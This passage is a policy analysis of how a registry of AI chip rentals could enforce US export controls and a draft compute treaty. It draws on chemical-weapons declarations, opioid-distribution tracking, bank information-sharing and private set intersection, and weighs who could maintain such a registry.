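The draft treaty could leave customers out because its ban applies to everyone, so a customer's nationality makes little difference. Governments would have to report any training run above 10²² operations before it began, including the code, the data and the expected size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Scher and colleagues note that countries outside the treaty could still rent chips covered by it, as long as they did nothing prohibited. A Malaysian data center serving Alibaba could therefore comply with the treaty and still need a US license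 under the November 2026 rule.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify large customers, ask about their projects and log all their use under their verified identities. The companies would refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified and report suspicious requests. Auditors could then compare the logs with the chip records. Software might flag a chip that belonged to one laboratory but was reported in use in another region, or a customer that used more hours than its declared project needed.

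But the customer logs would stay with the providers, as in the 2024 US draft. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a customer could split one large training run into smaller ones, and that regulators would have to link use across separate clusters to detect this. They describe a central database for tracking chips, but no equally specific way to add up one customer's rentals.

The nonprofit register comes closest to a registry of compute users because it treats a rental as a temporary transfer. Each company would prove its identity once, when it opened an account, and name the people who ultimately controlled it. A cloud company would record each rental on the customer's account within about seven days of its start and add the end date once known. The register could then total a company's rentals across providers if the company used one account or the register linked its subsidiaries.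 For export controls, each account would also need to name the ultimate parent and its headquarters.

The proposal makes the register public by default, so that researchers could look for hidden activity and everyone could see who controlled the chips. Customers would probably resist this more than any other part. An AI company's rivals could see it rent thousands of extra chips and guess that it was about to train a new model. The proposal also describes more restricted options, such as limiting access to member governments or approved researchers.

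To encourage honest reporting, chipmakers could pay a deposit of, say, 5% of each chip's price, which the register would return to the chip's current owner over five years. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned at $400 a year. A smuggler might treat the lost refunds as a business expense, but investigators could still learn from an unclaimed refund which chip to look for and who last held it.

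### Chips already sold and chips made in China

A count that starts today would miss chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

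The buildings are harder to find. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by their unusual cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

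The November 2026 rule starts at about 760 H100s, less than a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect. Officials enforcing it would therefore depend on sales records, tips and declarations to find smaller sites. The draft treaty sets an even lower limit of 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP, and

12,000,000 ÷ 253,000 ≈ 47,

so clusters a forty-seventh the size of the rule's threshold would have to be in the register. Governments would have 120 days to find them. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those below 100 to be quite difficult. They also recognize that a government could sabotage its own search.

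TSMC's production records don't cover chips made in China, and foreign monitors could count those chips at the factory only if China agreed. Without that agreement, other countries could track the chipmaking machines that China imports and estimate how many chips it could produce, but they wouldn't learn the chips' serial numbers or owners. Under the draft treaty, factories without adequate monitoring would have to stop making AI chips, but this too would require China's consent.

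Uncounted chips matter more for a treaty than for export controls. A limit on the world's largest training runs could fail if one country had a large supply of uncounted chips. US officials can check who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia without knowing how many chips a factory in Shanghai has made.

### How states declare chemicals

Governments already run an international declaration system for goods with both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and also covers ingredients that have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes but is also a raw material for mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how easily someone could misuse them.

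Companies report to their own government, which combines their figures and sends them to the international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). BIS handles this for American industry. In Britain, companies, universities and government bodies supply data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

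Each year, member states declare their activities in the previous year and the activities they expect at certain sites in the next year, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. Inspectors visit declared sites, check records and can take samples. A member that suspects cheating can request a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection, to another member's territory.

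By the end of 2024, every member except Tonga had submitted its first declaration, according to the OPCW (2025). Scher and colleagues report that members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The system has worked less well against powerful or uncooperative governments, particularly in war zones.

The OPCW also compares what one country says it exported with what another says it imported. This check is the closest precedent for matching a chip seller's report with a buyer's. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* gives figures for 2019. Members declared 1,603 transfers of chemicals on the second and third schedules, of which 817 were large enough to require a declaration. The two sides' figures disagreed in 581 of these, involving 92 countries:

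581 ÷ 817 ≈ 71%.

Earlier years had similar rates. Probably far fewer than 71% of these shipments were diverted. Countries have used different methods to report their trade, and the WTO describes guidance that the convention's members adopted to make those methods more consistent. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January could also appear in two different years. Still, these mismatches make real diversions harder to notice. In November 2024, officials from 128 countries were still discussing how to resolve them, according to the OPCW (2025).

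A chip register should produce fewer false alarms than a chemical register because chips have serial numbers. Two companies can compare serial numbers to find which chip is missing, whereas governments comparing tons of a chemical can see only that their totals differ.

### Why declarations work less well for rented chips

Companies use chemicals up, which lets inspectors learn something about use from quantities alone. At any factory,

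opening stock + production + imports − consumption − exports = closing stock.

A company that claims to have consumed far more of a chemical than its products require has to explain where the rest went. Chips are not used up, so an operator with 1,000 chips in January should still have the same 1,000 in December, whether it rented them to a hospital or to an AI company in Shanghai. This makes chips easier to count than chemicals, but inspectors can't learn anything about the customer from the count.

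Chemical declarations are also slow. Britain sent in its 2024 figures on March 18, 2025, according to the UK government, so the OPCW did not learn about January 2024 activity until more than 14 months later. That may be soon enough to detect a weapons program that needs years of production, but a customer renting chips could train a model and close its account in a few weeks.

The draft treaty's register, which governments would update at least every 90 days, could miss a short rental. Renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days could provide more than twice the 10²⁴ operations at which the treaty would ban training, and the rental could start and end between two updates. The treaty would therefore add continuous monitoring at each site. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors at nuclear facilities. But a camera in a server room can't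 identify a customer who logs in from another country. To catch short rentals, a registry of users would need frequent reports from providers' account systems.

### Would China take part?

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention all accept the same ban and inspections, but US chip controls treat countries differently, and China is their main target. If an international register served only to enforce those controls, China would be helping to restrict its own companies by joining. Chinese companies that cooperated could also face lawsuits under the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

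China would therefore need something in return. Shavit suggests the two governments could agree on acceptable uses for restricted chips. If the United States could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, it might relax its controls. BIS's January 2026 rule, with its list of remote users, offers a limited version of this exchange, but it gives China no right to inspect anything in the United States.

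The draft treaty offers China far more. China and the United States would be the first two members of its governing council, each with a veto over the technical body's decisions. AI chip sales would normally be allowed between member countries and refused to countries outside the treaty. A Chinese company could then buy chips that BIS now keeps from it, if they went to a monitored site. The register would in effect replace US chip controls on China, so it is a poor model for officials who want to keep the best chips out of the country.

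The United States would also have to open its own data centers to inspection. It would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve American training runs. This would answer part of the Fudan scholars' objection that disclosure under American rules goes only one way. But Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that neither government currently has the political will to sign it.

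Taiwan is a further complication, because counting chips at the factory depends on TSMC and China would probably object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Other countries could also start a register without China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would begin with a register of chip transfers and later add random audits. Members would restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. That threat should persuade countries like Malaysia or Brazil to join, because they want to attract data centers. It is much weaker against China, because the United States already restricts China's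 supply and Chinese factories make some of their own chips.

A register without China could still cover much of the rental business that the November 2026 rule targets. If Malaysia took part, the operator in Johor would report its Chinese tenants, and China's government would not have to supply any information. The register would miss chips inside China, including smuggled ones. Its staff would also have to rely on public records or tenants' statements to find out which Chinese group a tenant belonged to.

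## What a registry would record and who could maintain it

Most of the facts a registry of compute users would need are already recorded, but in separate places. Megaspeed's contracts named its customer and the quantity of equipment. The LEI register, the worldwide list of company codes, links some subsidiaries to their parents, and BIS has records of the licenses it granted. Because nobody can combine these records, a customer's total use of AI chips can stay unknown even when every contract is accurate.

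### The fields and who could supply them

Each field in the table comes from an earlier case in which someone lacked the fact or had no way to pass it on.

| Field | Case that shows the need | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name, company code and headquarters | Operation Gatekeeper, where agents could find no business behind the named exporter | The customer, with checks by a code issuer |
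| Ultimate parent and its headquarters | Apex, a Singapore company that belonged to Alibaba | The customer, with checks against accounts and public registers |
| Chip type and count, owner and site | Megaspeed, which imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found | The manufacturer for the type, the owner and data center for the rest |
| Provider, resellers and final customer, with start and end dates | Speedmatrix, which could truthfully have named its own parent as its customer | Each company, for its own contracts |
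| Chip-hours | Slow training runs on few chips, which a limit on capacity misses | The provider's billing system |
| Class of workload | The exemption for recommender systems | The customer, with rough checks by the provider |
| License status | The January 2026 China rule, which ties some rights to being a named user | BIS and the license holder |
| Source of each entry and date of the last check | The LEI register, where 38% of records are out of date | The registry's staff |

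The chip entry should state how many chips of each type are at a site, without linking customers to serial numbers. Cloud software moves customers' work among machines, so those links would not last. A separate chip register could hold the serial numbers, and officials could compare the two records by site and owner.

Resellers are the hardest part of the chain to record because they want to protect their customer lists. One solution is to number the contracts. When a provider in Malaysia rents capacity to a reseller, it records the contract in the registry and receives a number. The reseller records its own customers under that number. Registry staff can trace the capacity to its final user, but the provider never sees the reseller's list. If the reseller has rented much more capacity than its entries account for, staff have a reason to ask where the rest went.

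The workload entry would rest mostly on the customer's word, so a registry could ask for it only when a customer claims an exemption.

License status matters partly because licenses can impose duties concerning later users, such as the screening that the January 2026 terms require (Federal Register, 2026). A reseller further down the chain may not know the chips came with such a condition.

Megaspeed's case suggests that a registry could include an optional field for whoever financed the chips or holds them as security. Malaysian corporate records already linked Speedmatrix's equipment to Apex, so registry staff could copy this information wherever public records include it.

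### Three rentals below the threshold

Suppose a company in Shanghai has subsidiaries in Singapore, Thailand and Japan. Each subsidiary rents 500 H100s from a different provider outside the United States, and the three providers have no connection with one another. Each provider sees

500 × 15,800 = 7,900,000 TPP,

which is about two-thirds of the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule. The group as a whole is using

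3 × 7,900,000 = 23,700,000 TPP,

or nearly twice the threshold.

The amount of computing also depends on time and on how fully the chips are used. Over 90 days the group rents

1,500 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 3,240,000 chip-hours.

At full speed on 16-bit numbers an H100 performs about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. Real jobs run more slowly because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of full speed the total is

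3,240,000 × 3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is more than four times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, but small by the standards of the largest AI companies. A single training run spread over three distant sites would probably achieve less than 40%. A group like this could more easily use the chips to adapt an existing model or run one for customers.

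Under current law, none of the three providers needs a license for its rental, because the rule adds up capacity only within one data center or across linked ones. If the customer joined the three clusters with its own software, BIS might argue that the clusters were linked. But the license test also depends on what the provider knows, and none of the providers would know about the other two.

Oddly, the group can rent 1,500 H100s without a license if it splits the order, but a seller needs a license to ship even one to any of the three subsidiaries, because their ultimate parent is in China.

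Each provider still has to investigate who owns its customer, but better checks by individual firms would not change the outcome. All three would discover the Shanghai parent, note that 7.9 million is below the limit and lawfully sign the contract.

A registry would help if BIS also amended the rule to apply the threshold to everything a corporate group rents. The second provider's contract would then bring the group's total to 15.8 million, so that provider would need a license, and the registry would let it find this out before signing.

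This check could fail if the three subsidiaries sign on the same day and providers report a week later, because all three providers would look up the group and find nothing. A provider's inquiry should therefore reserve the capacity for a few days, as an airline holds a seat while the passenger pays.

### What happens when one owner is wrong

Now suppose the Japanese subsidiary has a valid company code but has reported that it has no parent, so the registry lists it as an independent company. The registry then shows 15.8 million TPP for the Shanghai group and a separate 7.9 million for the Japanese firm.

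The error does not hide the breach of an amended rule, because the two remaining rentals total more than 12 million. Officials would estimate the group's computing at about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third too low. But if two of the three entries were wrong, every total would be 7.9 million and none would stand out. A group that knows how the registry works would hide its ownership of just enough subsidiaries to avoid detection.

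An innocent company could also suffer. Suppose the registry assigns the Japanese subsidiary to a different Chinese group, which lawfully rents 300 H100s:

300 × 15,800 + 7,900,000 = 12,640,000 TPP.

That group now appears to be over the limit, and its provider may refuse to renew its contract.

A registry could check declared ownership by comparing customers' payment and login details across providers. Two supposedly unrelated customers might pay from the same bank account or log in from the same network addresses, although a careful group would use separate accounts.

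### How drug distributors see one another's sales

American drug distributors faced much the same problem as the three providers. A pharmacy that wanted a suspicious quantity of opioids could buy an ordinary amount from each of several distributors. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had the combined figures in a reporting system called ARCOS. But the DEA did not share them with distributors and held each one responsible for detecting suspicious orders, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going*.

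The DEA introduced a lookup tool in February 2018, and a law passed that October required the agency to give companies access to anonymized data. The expanded version is open to more than 1,500 manufacturers and distributors (DEA, 2019). A distributor considering a new customer can see how many others have supplied that customer in the last six months of available data and how much each sold, but not their names. Companies had asked for this information. The tool still existed in November 2025, when it was one of the subjects of a seminar (DEA, 2025).

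This is good evidence for a narrow version of the claim that enforcement falls on firms without the means to do it. The distributors could not fully meet their legal duty using their own sales records, and the government had the figures they lacked. A domestic lookup tool gave them those figures without a worldwide registry. The announcement was made when the tool launched, so it can't show whether the tool reduced diversion.

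ARCOS tracks drugs as far as the pharmacy, hospital or clinic and contains nothing about patients. A compute registry that ended at the first customer would likewise miss anyone who bought from a reseller. Hiding sellers' names would also work less well for compute. If only four companies in a region can supply 500 H100s, a provider that sees one unnamed sale of that size may easily guess who made it.

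### Asking every provider the same question

A registry doesn't have to put all its records in one place. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask every bank in the country whether it has dealt with a particular suspect, and the banks keep their own files. FinCEN, the Treasury unit that handles money laundering, runs the system. FinCEN (2025) sets out the process:

1. A law enforcement agency certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing.
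2. FinCEN posts the suspect's name, address and other details on a secure website every two weeks.
3. Banks search their accounts for the past 12 months and certain other transactions for the past six.
4. A bank that finds a match has two weeks to report it. A bank that finds nothing does not reply.

A match is only a lead. To obtain the documents, the agency still needs a subpoena or another legal order.

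FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* (2025) gives unusually detailed costs. About 12,726 institutions take part and each spends around 44 hours a year on it, for a total of $67.5 million. FinCEN's own labor costs are about $1.1 million. The estimate assumes 580 names a year, so

$67.5 million ÷ 580 ≈ $116,000 per name, and
$116,000 ÷ 12,726 ≈ $9 per search.

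The annual total may be too low. It is based on 116 requests a year with about five names each, but FinCEN's running count of requests rose from 8,125 in September 2025 to 9,091 in June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). The two figures may count requests differently. FinCEN also assumes that a search takes four minutes on average, down from its 2022 estimate of 32 minutes.

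Asking compute providers would be far cheaper because there are few of them. If 200 providers each spent $9 on a search, one inquiry would cost about $1,800. Under the 32-minute estimate, each search would cost eight times as much, and the inquiry would cost about $14,400. Either sum is trivial compared with the price of a contract for 500 H100s.

In August 2026, BIS was trying to find out whether Moonshot AI was renting restricted chips, and from whom. A system like this would have given it answers in about two weeks, as long as the providers knew Moonshot's subsidiaries by name.

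Copying the banking system exactly would cause some problems. Every provider would learn that officials were interested in Moonshot, and any of them could warn it. Because FinCEN tells banks not to reply unless they find a match, it can't distinguish a bank that found nothing from one that never searched. With only 200 providers, officials could require an explicit "no". A match also shows only that a company is a customer, not how much it rents, so officials would have to request the quantities and add them up.

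### Comparing records without revealing them

Cryptographers have developed ways to search customer lists for a suspect without revealing the suspect's name to everyone. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes a case in which an agency has a watchlist and several banks have customer lists. Private set intersection lets the agency learn which suspects bank where, without showing the banks the watchlist or the agency the banks' other customers. Two compute providers could use the same method to find customers they share.

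The computation is quick. In tests reported in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), matching among 3 to 15 parties took about half a second when everyone followed the procedure, and up to 2.5 seconds with protection against parties that cheat. But an ordinary intersection contains only the names on every list, so if 15 providers took part, a customer of only three of them would not appear.

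*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a method that fits the problem better. It reveals only the names held by at least a chosen number of parties. It was designed to find network addresses that had contacted several institutions, which is a sign of a coordinated attack.

The method relies on a fact about curves. Three points are enough to determine a parabola, while any number of parabolas pass through two. Suppose the chosen number is three. The providers share a secret key, and each uses it to turn a customer's company code into the same hidden parabola, which always passes through zero at its starting point. For one customer the curve might be

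y = 2x² + 3x.

Provider 1 calculates the value at x = 1, which is 5. Providers 2 and 3 do the same at x = 2 and x = 3 and get 14 and 27. They send these numbers, without the customer's name, to a central collector that does not have the key. The collector fits a parabola through the three points and finds that it equals zero at x = 0, so the three numbers belong to the same customer. If provider 3 had sent 20, for some other customer, the parabola would equal −7 at x = 0, and the collector would discard that combination. With numbers from only two providers, the collector could learn nothing about the customer. The real system uses enormous numbers, so false matches are very unlikely.

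In a test with 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, the calculation took 170 seconds. A registry with thousands of customers would be easier to process because it would have fewer entries, although the work grows quickly with the number of institutions.

This method counts providers rather than adding up compute, so it would flag a customer renting one chip from each of three companies but miss a customer renting 700 chips from each of two. It would also miss the Shanghai group if the subsidiaries used their own codes, so providers would have to enter the ultimate parent's code, which is difficult to find.

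Adding quantities needs another technique, secure multiparty computation. In a simple version, each of the three providers splits its figure into three random parts. One provider might split 7.9 million into 31.2 million, −40.6 million and 17.3 million. Each provider keeps one part and sends one to each of the others, then adds up the parts it has and announces the result. The three results add up to 23.7 million, and no provider has seen another's figure. More elaborate versions can reveal only whether the total is over or under 12 million.

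These methods protect accurate records but do not prevent providers from submitting inaccurate ones. A provider can leave out a customer. It can also enter a company that is not its customer to find out whether other providers serve that company. Arpaci and colleagues say this second weakness remains even with protection against cheating.

Repeated questions can also reveal what a single answer hides. Suppose a provider may ask whether renting a customer a given number of H100s would take it over the limit. The limit is about 760 chips, so the provider can ask about 380, then about 190 or 570, and keep halving the range. Since

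2¹⁰ = 1,024,

ten yes-or-no answers are enough to work out the customer's existing rentals to within a single chip. The registry would have to restrict providers to genuine orders, with the customer's signature on each inquiry, and keep a log that auditors could check for this pattern.

Institutions often share data without the cryptography. The 106 Canadian institutions in the network security program that Arpaci and colleagues studied currently send their logs in readable form to a trusted operator. A compute registry could start the same way where customers trust its operator, and use the confidential methods where they don't, for example between governments.

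### Who may look, and who corrects mistakes

The registry's users need different amounts of information. A provider filling an order needs to know only whether the order would take the customer's group over the limit. A customer should be able to see and challenge its own entry. Officials investigating a possible violation may need the names and contracts. The banking system offers a reasonable model for this, in which investigators certify why they are asking, receive a lead and then use ordinary legal powers to get the documents. The public could see totals by country, published with a delay.

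Providers might also need to discuss a suspicious customer with each other. Section 314(b) of the same American law lets banks do so voluntarily and protects them from liability. FinCEN confirmed in June 2026 that banks may share this information in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026). Many compute providers would not risk sharing it without similar protection from lawmakers.

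Singapore runs a stricter arrangement called COSMIC, which covers the misuse of companies among other subjects. Six large banks share information about a customer only if its behavior raises enough warning signs to meet set thresholds. *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs, announces plans to include more banks and permit sharing in other significant cases. Fintech News Singapore reports that shared information has led banks to file additional reports and close a significant number of suspicious accounts. The closures are not clear evidence of success, because some of the accounts may have belonged to legitimate customers. The country's financial regulator names this as a risk of sharing more widely.

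False matches are a common complaint about the American system. Six of the eight organizations that commented on it in 2025 asked for more identifying details in each request, because banks waste time ruling out people with similar names. Company codes would prevent many false matches in a compute registry, but they would not catch errors about which parent a company belongs to, as in the example of the innocent Chinese group.

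COSMIC has a sensible rule for such cases. The Edge Singapore reports that a bank should not end its relationship with a customer solely because of what it learns on the platform, even if another bank has put the customer on the watchlist. A compute provider could similarly leave existing service running, withhold extra capacity and give the customer a short, fixed period to correct the record. This would limit the harm to an innocent customer, but a guilty one could also take advantage of the extra time.

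Lawmakers would have to decide who is liable for a wrong entry. A provider that reported its own contracts accurately and relied on the registry should have a defense, unless it had other reasons to doubt the customer's listed ownership. A customer that lied about its parent company should face the penalty instead. Without this defense, providers would probably keep refusing all Chinese customers, since checking the registry would not reduce their risk.

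### Four possible maintainers

The table compares four kinds of organization that could run a registry. The entries on cost and speed are judgments based on similar systems, because no government has built such a registry.

| | BIS | Group of allied governments | Industry body under public oversight | Treaty organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Strong over American chips sent abroad, weak over rentals in the United States | Strong on each member's territory | None unless governments require membership | Strong on paper, but depends on members |
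| Coverage | Mainly places where BIS requires licenses | Members' providers, whatever chips they use | Potentially worldwide | Potentially worldwide, including China |
| Trust | Low among foreign customers and governments | Moderate, if all members can consult it | Fairly high if rivals cannot see the records | High if members have equal rights |
| Cost | Low at first | Moderate, with an office in each country | Moderate, paid from fees | High, especially with inspectors |
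| Speed | Months | A few years | A few years | Many years |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could start a registry without a new law by attaching conditions to the licenses it now requires for most AI chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries it singled out in November 2026. In 2024 it set up an approval program for data centers that let it demand on-site inspections and limit the computing power the centers supplied to companies of concern, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Requiring quarterly customer reports would be modest by comparison. BIS could refuse further chips to an operator that ignored the requirement. It also threatens to blacklist foreign companies involved in evading the November 2026 rule or temporarily ban exports to them.

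Such a record would leave out chips that operators received before they needed licenses, chips in countries such as Japan, where most buyers don't need a license, and chips sold to exempt American-owned buyers.

Trust is a bigger problem for BIS. Foreign cloud companies would be giving their customer lists to the agency that decides whether they get chips, and they compete with American companies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and a trade truce with China determined whether the Affiliates Rule applied. A Malaysian provider could reasonably doubt that BIS alone would decide how to use its data.

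A group of allied governments could solve some legal problems that BIS can't. If European countries joined and passed their own reporting laws, providers there would have a firmer basis under European privacy law for collecting ownership data. Singapore and Malaysia would also have more reason to supply records if they could consult the other members' records. Informal cooperation worked badly in the Megaspeed investigations, so a formal agreement would need deadlines for replies. Negotiating one among governments with different views of China could take years.

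An industry body would probably run the database most cheaply. It would know how cloud billing works and could charge fees. But providers would decide how closely to supervise themselves, and the largest would have an incentive to learn about smaller rivals' customers. A foundation whose directors can be replaced by public authorities, like the one behind the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system, would reduce both problems. Governments would still have to require membership, as financial regulators required LEIs.

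A treaty organization is the only one of the four that could plausibly register data centers in both China and the United States. It could also check declarations through inspections, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does. But China would have little reason to join one that enforced export controls, so a treaty organization is better suited to limits on AI development that apply to every country.

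Different organizations could hold different powers. Governments could make reporting a condition of receiving chips, and an independent foundation could run the matching, while providers kept the contracts. BIS could start with license conditions in the five countries and ask for the same fields and company codes that a later international system would need. This seems the most practical route, but once BIS had its own records, it might see little reason to share control of them.

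### Objections to having a registry at all

AI companies treat their computing plans as trade secrets because rivals could use them to predict when a new model is coming. A registry that released only yes-or-no answers and delayed statistics would keep most of this information from competitors. Customers already disclose the same facts to their computing providers, some of which develop rival models, so the additional risk comes mainly from the registry's staff and the governments entitled to query it. Companies would have more reason to object if one government could read the whole registry.

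Surveillance is a harder objection, because systems built for one purpose tend to acquire others. Section 314(a) originally served federal law enforcement agencies, and in 2010 FinCEN opened it to state, local and some foreign ones. One commenter in 2025 wanted investigators to get a warrant before using it. A compute registry could leave out ordinary people by covering only large rentals, and it would not need to record what customers type or train. Those limits would protect privacy, but a later government could lower the size threshold or give more agencies access. Writing the permitted uses into law would make such changes harder and more visible.

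A stolen copy of the registry would show foreign intelligence services where large clusters are and who depends on them. If providers kept the contracts and shared only coded matches, no single break-in would expose everything. The registry could also delete old entries. Some commenters on the banking system wanted similar limits on how long institutions keep data. Still, a thief who stole the key used to code the matches could identify customers by testing company codes one by one, so the registry would need to change its keys regularly and keep them away from the collector.

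Small providers would feel the work most. A small credit union told FinCEN that its matching software was expensive and still left staff with manual checks, and other commenters said the official cost estimate understated the burden on small banks. A minimum size would help. Suppose providers report only rentals above 1,200,000 TPP, a tenth of the threshold in the November rule. A customer can then rent 75 H100s without appearing, and

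75 × 15,800 = 1,185,000 TPP.

Ten such rentals come to 11,850,000 TPP, just under the full threshold, so a group would need eleven separate providers to exceed it without entering the registry. Splitting rentals this way is possible but awkward, and it would make the chips much less useful for training a single model. A lower minimum would catch more splitting and add more small companies to the registry.

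The registry would still require someone to establish who owns each large customer, which costs far more than a name search. A shared system could save money because three providers serving the same Shanghai-owned group could use one verified entry instead of each tracing its ownership.

Some customers would move to providers outside the system. Providers that want new Nvidia chips have a strong reason to stay in it, as their sellers' ban on Chinese customers showed, but that reason does not apply to operators using smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Operators that already have all the chips they need could also leave, taking the customers that most want to avoid scrutiny. The registry would then increasingly consist of well-behaved companies as it lost the ones officials cared about.

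The size of that problem depends on how much capacity is available outside. A customer looking for 1,500 H100s might find them among chips that operators have resold since November 2026. A customer looking for 100,000 would have far fewer sources, and a site that large would be easier to find by satellite. Registration would therefore work best for the biggest users. For clusters of several hundred chips, near the threshold BIS chose, officials would still depend heavily on tips and sellers who question their customers.
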